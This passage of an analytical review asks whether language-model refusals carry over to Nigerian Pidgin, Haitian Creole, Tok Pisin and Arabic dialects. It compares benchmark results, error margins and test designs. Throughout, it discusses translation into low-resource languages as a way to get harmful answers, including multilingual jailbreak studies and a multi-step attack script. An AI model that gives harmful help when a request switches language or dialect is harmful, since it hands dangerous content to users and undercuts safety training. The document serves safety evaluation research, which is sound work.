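Nearly all of the overall increase in harmful answers comes from the stereotypes category. Across the other three categories, the average harmful-answer rate was 0.26 in English and 0.27 in Pidgin. For harmful instructions, which cover dangerous and illegal acts, the average refusal and harmful-answer rates were the same in both languages. In Yoruba, the refusal rate for harmful instructions dropped to 0.12. The paper gives no breakdown by both model and category, so some models may have handled these instructions worse in Pidgin than in English, and others better.

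This equal treatment is only partly reassuring, because the models still gave harmful answers to more than a quarter of these requests in both languages.

Stereotyping is harder to judge. Annotators had to count a reply as harmful if it promoted a negative or "overly positive" generalisation about a Nigerian group, which is a broad definition. One of the Yoruba prompts printed in the paper asks only what beliefs exist in Nigeria about followers of traditional religions. A model has little reason to refuse that, and a good answer would explain the beliefs without endorsing them. The low refusal rate in English (0.18) suggests that models often answered such requests. In Pidgin, more of those answers seem to have repeated the stereotype.

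The Pidgin annotators may also have been stricter about stereotypes than the English ones. Having people who judge both languages rescore the responses would help settle this. The category matters in practice because Udeze and Voigt found in *Language Choice in Nigerian Social Media Hate Speech* that Pidgin was disproportionately common in hateful and offensive posts.

Poor comprehension cannot account for most of the increase in harmful answers. Stereotypes were the best understood category in Pidgin, at 0.86, only 5 points below English, while harmful answers rose by 18 points. This counts somewhat against the explanation that models give harmful answers because they misunderstand the request, although a model could score well on comprehension by understanding a request's topic while missing its intent.

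### Whether safety training transfers to Pidgin

With 120 replies per model and language, many of the differences could be chance. An approximate 95% margin for a safety gap is:

margin = 1.96 × √( e(1 − e)/120 + p(1 − p)/120 )

GPT-4o Mini gave harmful answers at a rate of 0.18 in English and 0.23 in Pidgin. The margin of error is about 0.10, twice the gap between the two rates.

| | Safety gap in Pidgin | Approximate 95% range |
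|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | +0.15 | +0.05 to +0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.15 | +0.04 to +0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.12 | 0.00 to +0.24 |
| GPT-4o Mini | +0.05 | −0.05 to +0.15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.01 | −0.09 to +0.07 |
| Aya 101 | −0.12 | −0.25 to +0.01 |

Only Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B clearly gave more harmful answers in Pidgin, and Llama 3.1 8B was borderline. Only Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell by clearly more than chance would explain. These ranges treat the English and Pidgin samples as independent. If the annotators scored the same requests in both languages, a paired comparison could be more precise, but the paper does not report one. Scoring all 400 of GPT-4o Mini's replies would still leave a margin of error of almost 0.06, so detecting a gap of 0.05 would require more requests.

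The conclusion also looks too broad when each language's refusal rate is compared with the English rate. On average, the Pidgin rate was 84% of the English rate and the Yoruba rate was 27% of it, with Gemini accounting for nearly all of the Yoruba figure. "Does not transfer" is a fair summary for Yoruba in five of the six models. For Pidgin, it would be more accurate to say that refusal mostly transfers, but some models give more harmful answers when they don't refuse.

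The English refusal rate is unusually low, which limits how far it could fall in Pidgin. Llama 3.1 8B refused only 21% of these English requests. In Unkad Labs' *SomaliBench*, the same model refused 97% of 100 English requests but only 7% of the Somali versions. Those requests were derived from HarmBench and AdvBench, two of the four public sets that Anyanwu and colleagues also used. Their newly written requests and stereotype category probably explain much of the difference between the two English rates. A model that refuses nearly all the English requests would give a clearer test of whether refusal falls in Pidgin.

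GPT-4o Mini's comprehension scores need correcting too, since annotators probably gave its stock refusals no credit. That would explain why it scored higher in Yoruba (0.72), where it refused almost nothing, than in English (0.50). If none of its refusals earned credit, it understood about 94% of the requests it did not refuse in English, 87% in Pidgin and 73% in Yoruba, a much more plausible order.

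Anyanwu and colleagues report that models with better comprehension of Pidgin gave fewer harmful answers (r = −0.76). With only six models, the 95% range for that correlation runs from −0.97 to +0.13, so it could easily be due to chance. Counting all of GPT-4o Mini's Pidgin refusals as understood would strengthen the correlation to about −0.96. Even then, the correlation may arise because developers who train on more languages also do more safety training, rather than because comprehension makes models safer. That could explain why Gemini does well on both comprehension and safety.

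The models are also old. Most came out in 2024, and none was close to the best available when the study appeared. Newer models have been tested in Yoruba, though not in Pidgin. On directly translated requests, Akinode and colleagues' results for Yoruba give refusal rates of 64% for GPT-4o, 79% for GPT-5.2 and 85% for Claude Opus 4.8. A newer model is not always safer, since Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 98% of the requests in English but only 20% in Yoruba.

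*AfriGuard* reports risk scores of 98.8 in English and 96.7 in the African languages for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 87.8 and 82.7 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, which may favour Luna because they are from the same family. These gaps are much smaller than the 44 points that Llama 3.1 8B lost on the same test. Since models generally understand Pidgin better than Yoruba, the strongest current models probably refuse almost as reliably in Pidgin as in English. Small models, which many developers use because they are cheap, are more likely to refuse less reliably in Pidgin.

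### Other Pidgin data

There is more data on Nigerian Pidgin than there are test results. For *Amplify Initiative* (Rashid, van Liemt and colleagues, 2025), 155 experts in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda wrote 8,091 queries likely to draw unsafe replies from a model. The experts included doctors, teachers and religious leaders. Over 60% of the queries are in English, and the rest are in six other languages, including Nigerian Pidgin. The project did not test any model on the queries.

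Many of the queries describe a false belief, for instance about a disease, and ask whether it is true. A model should answer these queries and correct the belief, so refusal rate would be the wrong measure for much of this set. Annotators could instead score the replies for accuracy and harm.

In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) built a safety benchmark from the same collection. They generated rules and conversations from a subset of the English queries, then translated these into African languages with Google Translate. The final benchmark covers ten African languages, but not Pidgin.

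A crowdsourced African safety benchmark also lacks a Pidgin test. The GSMA, an association of mobile operators, and the data science platform Zindi ran a contest in which participants tried to make models misbehave. Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) lists 18 supported languages, including Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba but not Pidgin. The contest produced a set of 4,216 tests, in which the most common languages are Swahili (33.4%), Hausa (21.6%) and Yoruba (14.1%), according to the GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*. Some mixed-language entries may contain Pidgin, but Pidgin has no label of its own.

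The contest could not have produced a refusal rate. In *Final Scores Are Live*, meganomaly (2026) explained on behalf of Zindi that a prompt entered the benchmark only if the target model reliably repeated the unsafe behaviour. The benchmark excluded refusals and broken replies, so it contains only successful attacks from the 42,329 submitted. Researchers could still run the 4,216 prompts on other models, but *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* (tech.africa, 2026) notes that the published material has no results for any model.

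A direct follow-up exists only as a plan. Manifund's *systematic mapping of safety guardrail bypasses via dialect prompting* is an undated funding proposal from a developer in Nigeria. Native speakers would rewrite more than 100 harmful requests in natural Pidgin and in Pidgin mixed with English, to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The results would be more relevant to current models, but with about 100 requests, their margins of error would be wider than those above.

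### Why Pidgin cannot separate wording from meaning

Models refused far more often in Pidgin than in Yoruba, but this does not show what refusal depends on, because all the accounts can explain it. Pidgin shares much of its vocabulary with English. If refusal depends on familiar words, a Pidgin request contains more of them than a Yoruba request does. If it depends on meaning, the shared vocabulary helps the model understand the request and recognise the harm. On the weak-link account, the shared vocabulary could produce a stronger internal signal. Each account predicts the most refusals in English, fewer in Pidgin and the fewest in Yoruba, which is the order that Anyanwu and colleagues found on average.

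Measuring the internal refusal signal in Pidgin would not be enough to show whether the model is reacting to English-looking words or to the meaning those words help it grasp. Oppong and colleagues found little of the English refusal signal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, none of which shares much everyday vocabulary with English. If the same measurement found most of the signal intact in Pidgin, either explanation could account for the result.

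To tell the accounts apart, researchers would have to vary the words and the intent separately. Pidgin makes this possible because it has both words that an English reader would not recognise, such as *wahala* ("trouble") and *pikin* ("child"), and English-looking words whose meaning has changed. The following predictions assume that the model understands every request.

| Pidgin request | Wording account | Meaning account |
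|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming English-looking words | Refuse | Refuse |
| Harmful, without such words | Answer | Refuse |
| Harmless, with alarming English-looking words | Refuse | Answer |
| Harmless, without such words | Answer | Answer |

The accounts' predictions differ only in the two middle rows. On the weak-link account, failures are possible in the second row, provided that the model detected the harm internally. Anyanwu and colleagues' requests are all meant to be harmful and explicit, so most of them probably belong in the first row, where the predictions match. The stereotype requests may come closer to the second row, because they can be harmful without naming anything dangerous. Models also did worst on these requests in Pidgin, as the wording account would predict. But stereotypes differ from dangerous instructions in much more than vocabulary, and the refusal rate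 for stereotype requests was already low in English.

The way Pidgin is written also complicates the evidence. In the translation test by Adelani and colleagues, the BBC's style of Pidgin shared far more words with English than the Pidgin Wikipedia's did. A translator who wrote like the BBC would have made the requests look more like English and probably easier for the model to understand. Better results with the BBC's style would therefore fit every account, unless the researchers also showed that the model understood both styles equally well.

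## Haitian Creole, Tok Pisin and why creoles are seldom tested

Tests in Haitian Creole could reveal more about what refusal depends on than tests in Nigerian Pidgin, because few Haitian Creole words look like English, yet strong models understand the language well. At least three studies have tested refusal in it. The largest found that most commercial and mid-sized models were more likely to help with harmful requests in Haitian Creole than in English, but no native speaker checked the requests or the replies. There seems to be no published test of refusal in Tok Pisin.

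### Two early tests

Puttaparthi, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of ChatGPT Reliability Through Multilingual Inquiries*, asked ChatGPT 30 questions about committing crimes, each in 121 languages. ChatGPT refused all 30 in English. Across all the languages, it refused 46.3% and gave practical help with 5.1%. Most of the other replies were irrelevant or unintelligible.

The labellers marked 8 of the 30 Haitian Creole replies as "suspicious", meaning that ChatGPT had understood the question and offered no practical help, but some of its wording might contain a clue. Only Kazakh, Tajik and Tamil had more such replies. The paper has no full breakdown for Haitian Creole, though it opens with the example of a question about violence that ChatGPT refused to answer in English but answered in Haitian Creole.

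Three students and a professor at an English-speaking university labelled the replies, which they read through Google Translate. An awkward translation could easily have made a refusal look suspicious. The test used ChatGPT as it was in 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

In *Preliminary Results of LLM Vulnerability Testing in Less Common Languages*, Kumar, Mardi and colleagues (2026) took an existing 20-step English attack script and ran it on leading models in French, Japanese, Hebrew, Arabic and Haitian Creole. The results varied widely between languages and models, and no model resisted completely. A script like this tests much more than language, so the results are weak evidence of how models handle ordinary requests in Haitian Creole.

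### Ten models that could open a web page

The best evidence comes from *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, published in October 2026. Each of its 296 harmful requests included the address of a web page that directly helped with the harmful task. A model could decline at once, or open the page and then refuse or help. The page stayed in English, and only the language of the request changed.

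The table covers the six larger models. The researchers measured comprehension separately by asking each model to summarise the request in English. The last two columns show the rate of harmful answers across all requests, calculated by multiplying the share of pages opened by the share of the resulting answers that an AI judge rated harmful.

| | Understood, Haitian | Opened page, English | Opened page, Haitian | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, Haitian |
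|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95.3% | 46.3% | 78.7% | 21.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.0% | 39.5% | 100% | 29.0% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.6% | 49.2% | 65.6% | 10.5% | 24.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.4% | 21.3% | 73.6% | 9.5% | 27.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.2% | 34.1% | 35.4% | 26.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 77.7% | 32.1% | 43.2% | 11.1% | 18.6% |

All four commercial models (the first four rows) gave many more harmful answers in Haitian Creole, and for three of them the rate more than doubled. Gemma 4 hardly changed, apart from a few extra harmful answers that it gave without opening the page.

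Misunderstanding can't explain most of this. GPT-4.1 is the clearest case. In the comprehension check, where it also had to classify each request as harmful or safe, it labelled 98.6% of the Haitian requests harmful, almost the same as in English (99.7%). Yet it gave harmful answers to nearly half of the Haitian requests. The weak-link account predicts this result, but the meaning account has trouble explaining it. The check did tell the model to act as a safety classifier, so it may have noticed harm there that it overlooked when it was simply trying to help. But if the model understands the intent only when asked about it, the meaning account is much weaker.

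The four smaller models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, understood only 48.4% of the Haitian requests. They opened 94% of the pages, compared with 62% in English. An automated audit classified 42% of their harmless answers as refusals and 54% as unusable, compared with 70% and 24% in English. Qwen2.5-3B understood just 30% of the Haitian requests, so its slight apparent safety advantage in Haitian Creole is another case of low comprehension that looks like safety.

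Comprehension and caution don't rise together across languages either. Of the four lower-resource languages in the study, the small models understood Haitian Creole best, slightly ahead of Swahili, although a large public web collection has about five times as much Swahili. Haitian Creole's French vocabulary may have helped. But averaged over all ten models, the share of pages opened was 30 percentage points higher in Haitian Creole than in English, the largest increase for any language.

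Gemini's figure of 100% looks odd, because the model opened between 39% and 48% of the pages in English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo and Swahili, but every page in Lao and Haitian Creole. The researchers used a different translation model for those two languages, and for Gemma 4 they also used different length limits, so they probably ran the two languages separately, and something besides language may have changed. Leaving Gemini out barely changes the overall result, since the other three commercial models still went from opening 39% of the pages to 73%.

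The lack of harmless requests in Haitian Creole matters more, because a model might open any page when it receives a request in an unfamiliar language. The researchers tested this in Igbo. The commercial models opened about 95% of the pages for harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but the share for harmful requests rose from 39% in English to 73% in Igbo, so their caution had weakened. The small models opened 94% of the pages for harmless Igbo requests and 92% for harmful ones, so they treated the two almost alike. The Haitian Creole results could reflect either pattern.

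An AI model also translated the requests. A second model rated 96.6% of the Haitian translations as fully preserving the meaning and harmful intent, the highest share among the lower-resource languages, and excluding the rest did not change the findings. The labels given to replies also look fairly stable. When the researchers translated 76 Haitian replies into English and scored them again, 94.7% kept the same label. But both checks relied on AI models, and the researchers say they couldn't find suitable native speakers to validate the translations.

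The harmful-answer rates would probably be lower in an ordinary chat, because the model in this test had a page of harmful material to draw on. About a quarter of the requests were for copyrighted text, which most models readily fetched even in English. But changing the language also affected more serious requests. On average, the ten models opened the page for 19% of the requests about illegal acts in English and 64% in Haitian Creole.

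### Whether plain translation still works

The four commercial models in that study date from 2025, and other tests suggest that translation alone seldom gets a commercial model to give a harmful answer in an ordinary chat. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) sent single harmful requests in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu to seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the requests in any language, with a high of 17.4% in isiZulu.

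To avoid bad translations, Marx and Dunaiski had each machine translation translated back into English and kept only those that closely matched the original. This left a small sample of 47 requests, so DeepSeek's 17.4% represents at most eight replies. The selection probably also favoured short, simple requests. Language clearly affected whether replies were harmful, harmless or irrelevant, but its effect on harmful replies alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.089).

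*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a much larger test, supports the same conclusion. It repeated the 2023 experiment by Deng and colleagues on 13 models from 2025 and 2026, with 81,900 prompts and replies in ten languages. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave unsafe replies in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese at rates within one percentage point of their rate in high-resource languages.

Smaller open models still give unsafe replies more often in some other languages than in English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe replies to 75 English requests, but 35 (9.3%) to 375 requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Software did the translation and labelled the replies.

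*LSR* (2026) reports that refusal rates fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages. This result and those of the other tests could both be correct, despite seeming to conflict, because *LSR* measures refusals while the others count harmful replies.

None of these four tests included a creole. If models handle Haitian Creole as they handle Swahili, the best current ones should refuse plain harmful requests in it almost as reliably as those in English. They may be less reliable when they work as agents that can open web pages, as many now do. The four commercial models above opened more pages for harmful requests in Haitian Creole than in English, even when the request gave no address and the model had to find a page itself (39.5%, compared with 14.9%).

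### Why creoles are seldom tested

There appears to be no published refusal test for Tok Pisin, Jamaican, Mauritian Creole or Papiamento, the creole of Aruba and Curaçao. This is partly because of how researchers choose languages. Puttaparthi and colleagues took every language that appeared in both a large web archive and Google Translate, so they included Haitian Creole, which the tools already supported. Pacific languages have much less tool support. Merx and colleagues note that Google Translate and NLLB, a widely used open translation model, cover Tok Pisin but not its close relatives Bislama and Solomon Pijin.

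Neglected languages also tend to stay neglected. Azime and colleagues chose the ten languages for *AfriGuard* by number of speakers, amount of text online, availability of qualified annotators and coverage in earlier datasets. These criteria are sensible, but a language that nobody has tested does badly on earlier coverage, and often on online text and available annotators too.

*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks and distinguishes three kinds of scarcity. A language can lack training text, tests, or the institutions and trained people to build them. Bengali still counts as low-resource despite having about 230 million native speakers. Nine of the ten general-ability benchmarks in the review focus on low-resource languages, but only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks do. This suggests that researchers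 often know how to collect good data in these languages but haven't yet applied that knowledge to testing safety.

Institutions seem to matter most for creoles. Mustafa and Wu scored each benchmark's design out of 18, and RabakBench, which includes Singlish, tied with one other benchmark for the top score of 14. Singapore has well-funded AI research, while Haiti and Papua New Guinea have very little. Of the three scarcities, lack of text probably affects Haitian Creole least, since the language has millions of translated sentences.

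### What developers publish about languages

Developers could test creoles themselves, but their published information about languages is often too general to show whether they have. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that classifies content under a written safety policy. OpenAI tested the model's multilingual ability with a general knowledge exam in 14 languages, none of them a creole. OpenAI acknowledges in the report that the exam doesn't directly measure how well the model classifies content.

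For a more recent model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the training data as strong in English, with substantial coverage of the official EU languages and "other languages from around the world". Haitian Creole, unlike French, is not an official EU language, so the summary doesn't show how much Haitian Creole text the model was trained on. The summary concerns training data, and a language can be well represented in that data without any safety testing.

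Overall scores are similarly limited because they don't show how results vary by language. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models did, but the increase could be even across languages or concentrated in a few. It is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google tests refusal in any creole.

### What a valid test needs

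A good test starts with translators who are native speakers. Puttaparthi and colleagues found that in some languages a question about money laundering was translated as one about washing money, and ChatGPT replied with advice on soap and detergent. The labellers counted such replies as misunderstandings, but the model had answered the question it received. A test that labelled replies only as harmful or harmless would count these as harmless and make the model look safe.

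Marx and Dunaiski describe the same effect in longer conversations. The models gave fewer harmful replies in isiXhosa and isiZulu than in English, but more irrelevant and garbled ones, so poor translation was probably hiding some of the harm. When native speakers corrected the text and took over the conversations, harmful replies rose by about 12 percentage points in both languages. But they also rose by 15 points when people took over in English, where there was nothing to translate, so Marx and Dunaiski go too far in calling translation quality the critical factor. People also adapted to what the model said, which may explain some of the rise. The garbled replies are better evidence that bad translation lowers measured harm.

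One translator can't represent spelling variation such as *Sa w* and *Saw* in Haitian Creole, so it is better to have several people write each request as they would in a message, and to report results for each spelling. Testers also have to choose which variety of a language to use. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, which covers a joint exercise by government AI safety bodies from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada. Because Cantonese has no standard written form, the Canadian team had to settle on Hong Kong Cantonese in traditional characters, then heavily edit machine translations that kept slipping into Mandarin. Machine translation into a creole could slip towards French or English in the same way.

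The joint exercise is also the best evidence that a test needs judges who are native speakers. The team gave prompts in ten languages to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, and both an AI model and people assessed the replies. The table shows how often the AI model's assessments differed from the people's.

| Language | AI judge and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less each |
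| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

Most often, a reply opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the AI judge accepted it because of the warning. Disagreement was highest in Japanese and low in Swahili, so it didn't simply follow the amount of text in a language. An AI judge that did well in another low-resource language may therefore still be unreliable in Haitian Creole.

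These errors are large enough to change a conclusion. For the stronger of the two models, people found 85.1% of the replies acceptable on average, and most languages came within 10 to 15 points of English. An AI judge that is wrong about 15% of the replies in one language and 3% in another could create a gap of that size or hide one.

Native judges also notice things that a translation loses. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, models tended to avoid a blunt no, which the reviewers attributed to politeness. A list of refusal phrases would miss many such replies. The Canadian reviewers also pointed out that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* is out of copyright in Canada, so a prompt meant to test respect for copyright did not test it there.

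The judges should score comprehension for every request, separately from harm. The summaries in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* are one way to score comprehension.

Finally, the test needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, to expose a model that refuses everything. *AfriGuard* has a good design for this, with two safe and two unsafe prompts for each local situation and three native speakers labeling each prompt.

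A test also has to be large enough. Suppose the true harmful-answer rate is e in English and p in the creole. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a test with separate samples in each language needs roughly this many harmful requests per language:

n = 7.85 × [ e(1 − e) + p(1 − p) ] / (p − e)²

Detecting a difference between rates of 18% and 23% takes about 1,020 requests in each language, while detecting one between 20% and 40% takes only about 80. A few hundred requests are therefore enough to find a large failure in a small model, but not the small gaps that probably remain in the best models. Using the same requests in both languages usually reduces the number needed somewhat.

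The table compares five tests with these requirements. Only the first three include a creole.

| | Native translators | Several spellings | Native judges | Comprehension | Harmless controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puttaparthi and colleagues, Haitian Creole | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Haitian Creole | No | No | No | Yes | No |
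| Anyanwu and colleagues, Nigerian Pidgin | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Azime and colleagues, ten African languages | Corrected machine translation | No | For a sample | Partly | Yes |
| Vij and colleagues, ten languages | Mixed | No | Yes | Partly | Some |

None of them samples several spellings, although doing so matters more for creoles than for most other languages. A proper test would not cost much. A few native speakers could write and judge several hundred requests in a few weeks, and Haitian Creole has many bilingual speakers in the United States, Canada and France.

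### What hidden lexifiers could reveal

In Nigerian Pidgin, the words that make a request easy to understand are often the ones that look alarming in English. Few Haitian Creole words look like English, but most of the six larger models still understood over 80% of the requests, so the language largely separates the effect of meaning from that of wording. The meaning account predicts that those models will refuse about as often as they do in English, while the wording account predicts that they will refuse much less. The results for GPT-4.1 and the two Claude models fit the wording account better, although they would also fit a weak internal signal.

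Comparing Haitian Creole with French would help narrow down the cause. If models refuse reliably in French but not in Haitian Creole, distance from English can't be the whole explanation, and the likely causes are the spelling, the grammar and the smaller amount of Haitian text. None of the Haitian studies reports that comparison in usable detail.

Tok Pisin allows a more direct experiment because most of its vocabulary comes from English, the main language of safety training. Researchers could take a request in normal Tok Pisin and respell each word as its English source. The harmless phrase *stap klostu wantaim mi olgeta taim* ("stay close to me at all times") would become "stop close to one time me all together time". Every word is now ordinary English, but the sentence is no easier to understand and may be harder.

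If respelling made models refuse more harmful requests without improving comprehension, that would be good evidence that refusal depends on wording. The harmless controls would then help distinguish two explanations. If a model reacts to the words themselves, it should also start refusing harmless requests that contain them, such as a question about how to treat a gunshot wound. If its internal signal was merely too weak, it should refuse more of the harmful requests but few additional harmless ones.

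Some evidence already hints that the written form matters on its own. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* also put the Hindi and Chinese requests into Latin letters, and the share of pages that the four commercial models opened rose from 43% to 70% for Hindi and from 44% to 74% for Chinese. But the paper didn't report whether the models still understood the romanised requests, and romanising Chinese loses a good deal of information because many different characters share one spelling. Tok Pisin and Haitian Creole avoid that difficulty because they are normally written in Latin letters and the models can already read their ordinary spelling.

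Haitian Creole is the more practical place to start. Models have been trained on more of it, so researchers can more easily find requests that a model demonstrably understands. Much of the available text in Tok Pisin is religious, so a model that failed to refuse a harmful request would more often have done so because it misunderstood the request.

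## Refusal along dialect continua

A writer can move along a dialect continuum, away from the standard, in small steps without changing the meaning. Refusal might weaken a little with each step, or it might hold until some point and then drop. There seems to be no published test designed to tell these patterns apart, but a 2026 study of Arabic comes close.

### Gradual decline or sudden drop

If refusal depends on a threshold, a steady loss of signal can produce either pattern. Suppose a model refuses when a request's score reaches 4. Harmful requests in the standard language average 5.6, and each step away from the standard lowers the average by 0.8. The refusal rate at each step then depends on how widely individual scores vary around the average. The invented figures below assume a normal distribution.

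| Steps from the standard | Average score | Refused, similar requests (standard deviation 0.4) | Refused, varied requests (standard deviation 1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 100% | 84% |
| 1 | 4.8 | 98% | 69% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 2% | 31% |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0% | 16% |

The signal fades at the same rate in both columns, but refusal drops sharply between steps 1 and 3 for the similar requests and declines gradually for the varied ones. A sudden drop in an average refusal rate may therefore reflect the choice of requests more than any boundary between dialects.

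A better test would follow each request separately. Native speakers would write versions of the same harmful request at five or six points along a continuum, for example from standard English to the Jamaican basilect, and researchers would record where the model stops refusing. They would repeat this with several hundred requests and add the usual comprehension checks and harmless controls.

The three accounts differ on where along the continuum refusal stops. On the meaning account, it stops where the model no longer understands the request's intent. On the weak-link account, it can stop earlier, while the model still understands the intent. On the wording account, it stops where the alarming words change form, even if the rest of the sentence is still close to the standard.

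### How understanding changes with distance

Comprehension seems to decline gradually. The most detailed evidence comes from Vietnamese, whose written standard is close to northern speech. Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, had speakers from six regions rewrite 400 test items in their own dialects. Their benchmark, VialectBench, tests reading comprehension, inference and emotion recognition, but not refusal.

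The second column below shows how much less predictable the dialect text was to a small language model than the standard text, where 1 means no difference. The other columns show the average change in score for ten models, in percentage points.

| Region, from north to south | Relative unpredictability | All tasks | Answering questions about a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.93 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
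| Thanh Hoa | 1.91 | −2.2 | −4.0 |
| Nghe An and Ha Tinh | 2.73 | −4.7 | −8.3 |
| Quang Binh to Hue | 3.33 | −6.2 | −9.8 |
| South-central coast | 1.90 | −2.4 | −6.7 |
| South | 1.49 | −1.8 | −2.3 |

The models performed gradually worse as the dialect became less predictable. The losses were largest in the centre of the country and smaller again towards the south, perhaps because southern speech, which includes that of Ho Chi Minh City, is more common online. For a model, a dialect's distance from the standard probably depends on how unusual the text is compared with its training data, which geography predicts poorly.

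Stronger models lost less. GPT-4o lost about 1 point on average, while Qwen2.5-3B lost 10.4 points in the dialects from Quang Binh to Hue. The rewriting may have caused some of the losses, since reviewers judged that only 72.1% of the rewrites fully preserved the meaning.

In the central dialects, the models got 6.5% of items wrong that they had answered correctly in the standard variety. If they misread harmful requests about as often, misunderstanding alone would reduce refusals only modestly.

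The evidence on English is thinner. In *That Ain't Right*, Coggins, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) asked three models 100 factual questions in standard American English, African American English and West African Pidgin. For example, part of one question became "what else pushin' the Amazon rainforest" in African American English and "wetin na one other factor dat na pushin' di amazon rainforest" in Pidgin. Software produced the dialect versions, and a speaker of the dialects reviewed them.

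| Wrong answers | Standard American English | African American English | West African Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45% | 48% | 53% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 54% | 57% | 64% |
| Grok-2 | 56% | 55% | 69% |

The error rates were high even in standard English, partly because the models did not receive the passages the questions were based on. African American English made little difference. Pidgin, which is farther from the standard, raised errors in all three models, though the increase was statistically significant only for GPT-4o Mini and Grok-2.

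The Nigerian Pidgin study by Anyanwu and colleagues also tested two of these models, and refusal fell by 2 points in Gemini and 10 points in GPT-4o Mini. The model that lost more accuracy also had the larger drop in refusal, but two models are far too few to establish a link between accuracy and refusal.

### The same requests in six varieties of Arabic

For *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) collected 8,270 harmful requests in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and had Gemini 3.5 Flash translate each one into five regional varieties. They tested three models built for Arabic (ALLaM 2, Fanar 2 and Karnak 1) and one general multilingual model, Qwen 3.8.

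The table shows harmful-answer rates as judged by Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, with borderline replies counted as harmful. The figures for the Arabic models give equal weight to eleven categories of harm. The Qwen figures give equal weight to every request, so they aren't comparable with the other columns.

| | ALLaM 2 (7B) | Fanar 2 (27B) | Karnak 1 (41B) | Qwen 3.8 (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
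| Standard Arabic | 7.4% | 11.4% | 21.5% | 1.4% |
| Saudi | 6.2% | 12.9% | 24.1% | 2.5% |
| Egyptian | 5.8% | 12.9% | 24.8% | 2.5% |
| Syrian | 6.6% | 12.7% | 25.7% | 2.8% |
| Lebanese | 6.4% | 13.6% | 26.6% | 2.7% |
| Moroccan | 8.3% | 12.5% | 25.9% | 3.6% |

Dialect raised the rate of harmful answers in three of the four models, but only by a few points. In ALLaM, the average change across the five dialects was too small to distinguish from zero.

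The rate doesn't rise consistently with distance from the standard either. Linguists generally regard Moroccan Arabic as one of the varieties farthest from the standard, and it had the highest rate in Qwen and ALLaM. But it had the lowest rate of the five dialects in Fanar, and the second highest in Karnak, after Lebanese. For the Arabic models, the margin of error on each change from the standard is between 1 and 2 points, so most of the ranking among dialects could be chance. In Karnak, the increase over the standard was already 2.6 points in Saudi Arabic and at most 5.1 points in any dialect. That would fit a small increase between the standard and the dialects, with little further change as the dialects become more distant.

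The type of harm often made more difference than the dialect. Qwen's rate of harmful answers to requests involving copyright and other intellectual property rose from 3.0% in standard Arabic to between 17.5% and 33.1% in the dialects. When all eleven categories are weighted equally, intellectual property accounts for more than half of Qwen's average increase.

For requests about weapons of mass destruction, Karnak's rate rose from 42.9% to between 50.2% and 59.3%, but ALLaM's fell from 19.5% to between 7.4% and 14.3%. ALLaM is the smallest of the four models, so it may have misunderstood more of these requests in dialect. The study did not measure comprehension, so this is only a guess.

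Qwen3Guard agreed with human judgments on 84.7% of a sample of 1,440 replies from the Arabic models. Its errors probably affected the varieties about equally, because 98.5% of those replies were in standard Arabic whatever the dialect of the request. The translations are a bigger concern, because a native speaker audited only 120 of them, all into Egyptian Arabic. If the translations into other dialects stayed too close to standard Arabic, the results would understate the effect of dialect.

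In *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having native speakers write the requests. They sent 500 harmful requests in standard Arabic and five dialects to seven models. The rate of harmful replies ranged from 0.2% for Qwen3.6-plus to 4.6% for GPT-4o Mini. The true rates are probably higher, because an AI judge labeled the replies, and comparing its labels with a person's showed that it tended to miss harmful ones.

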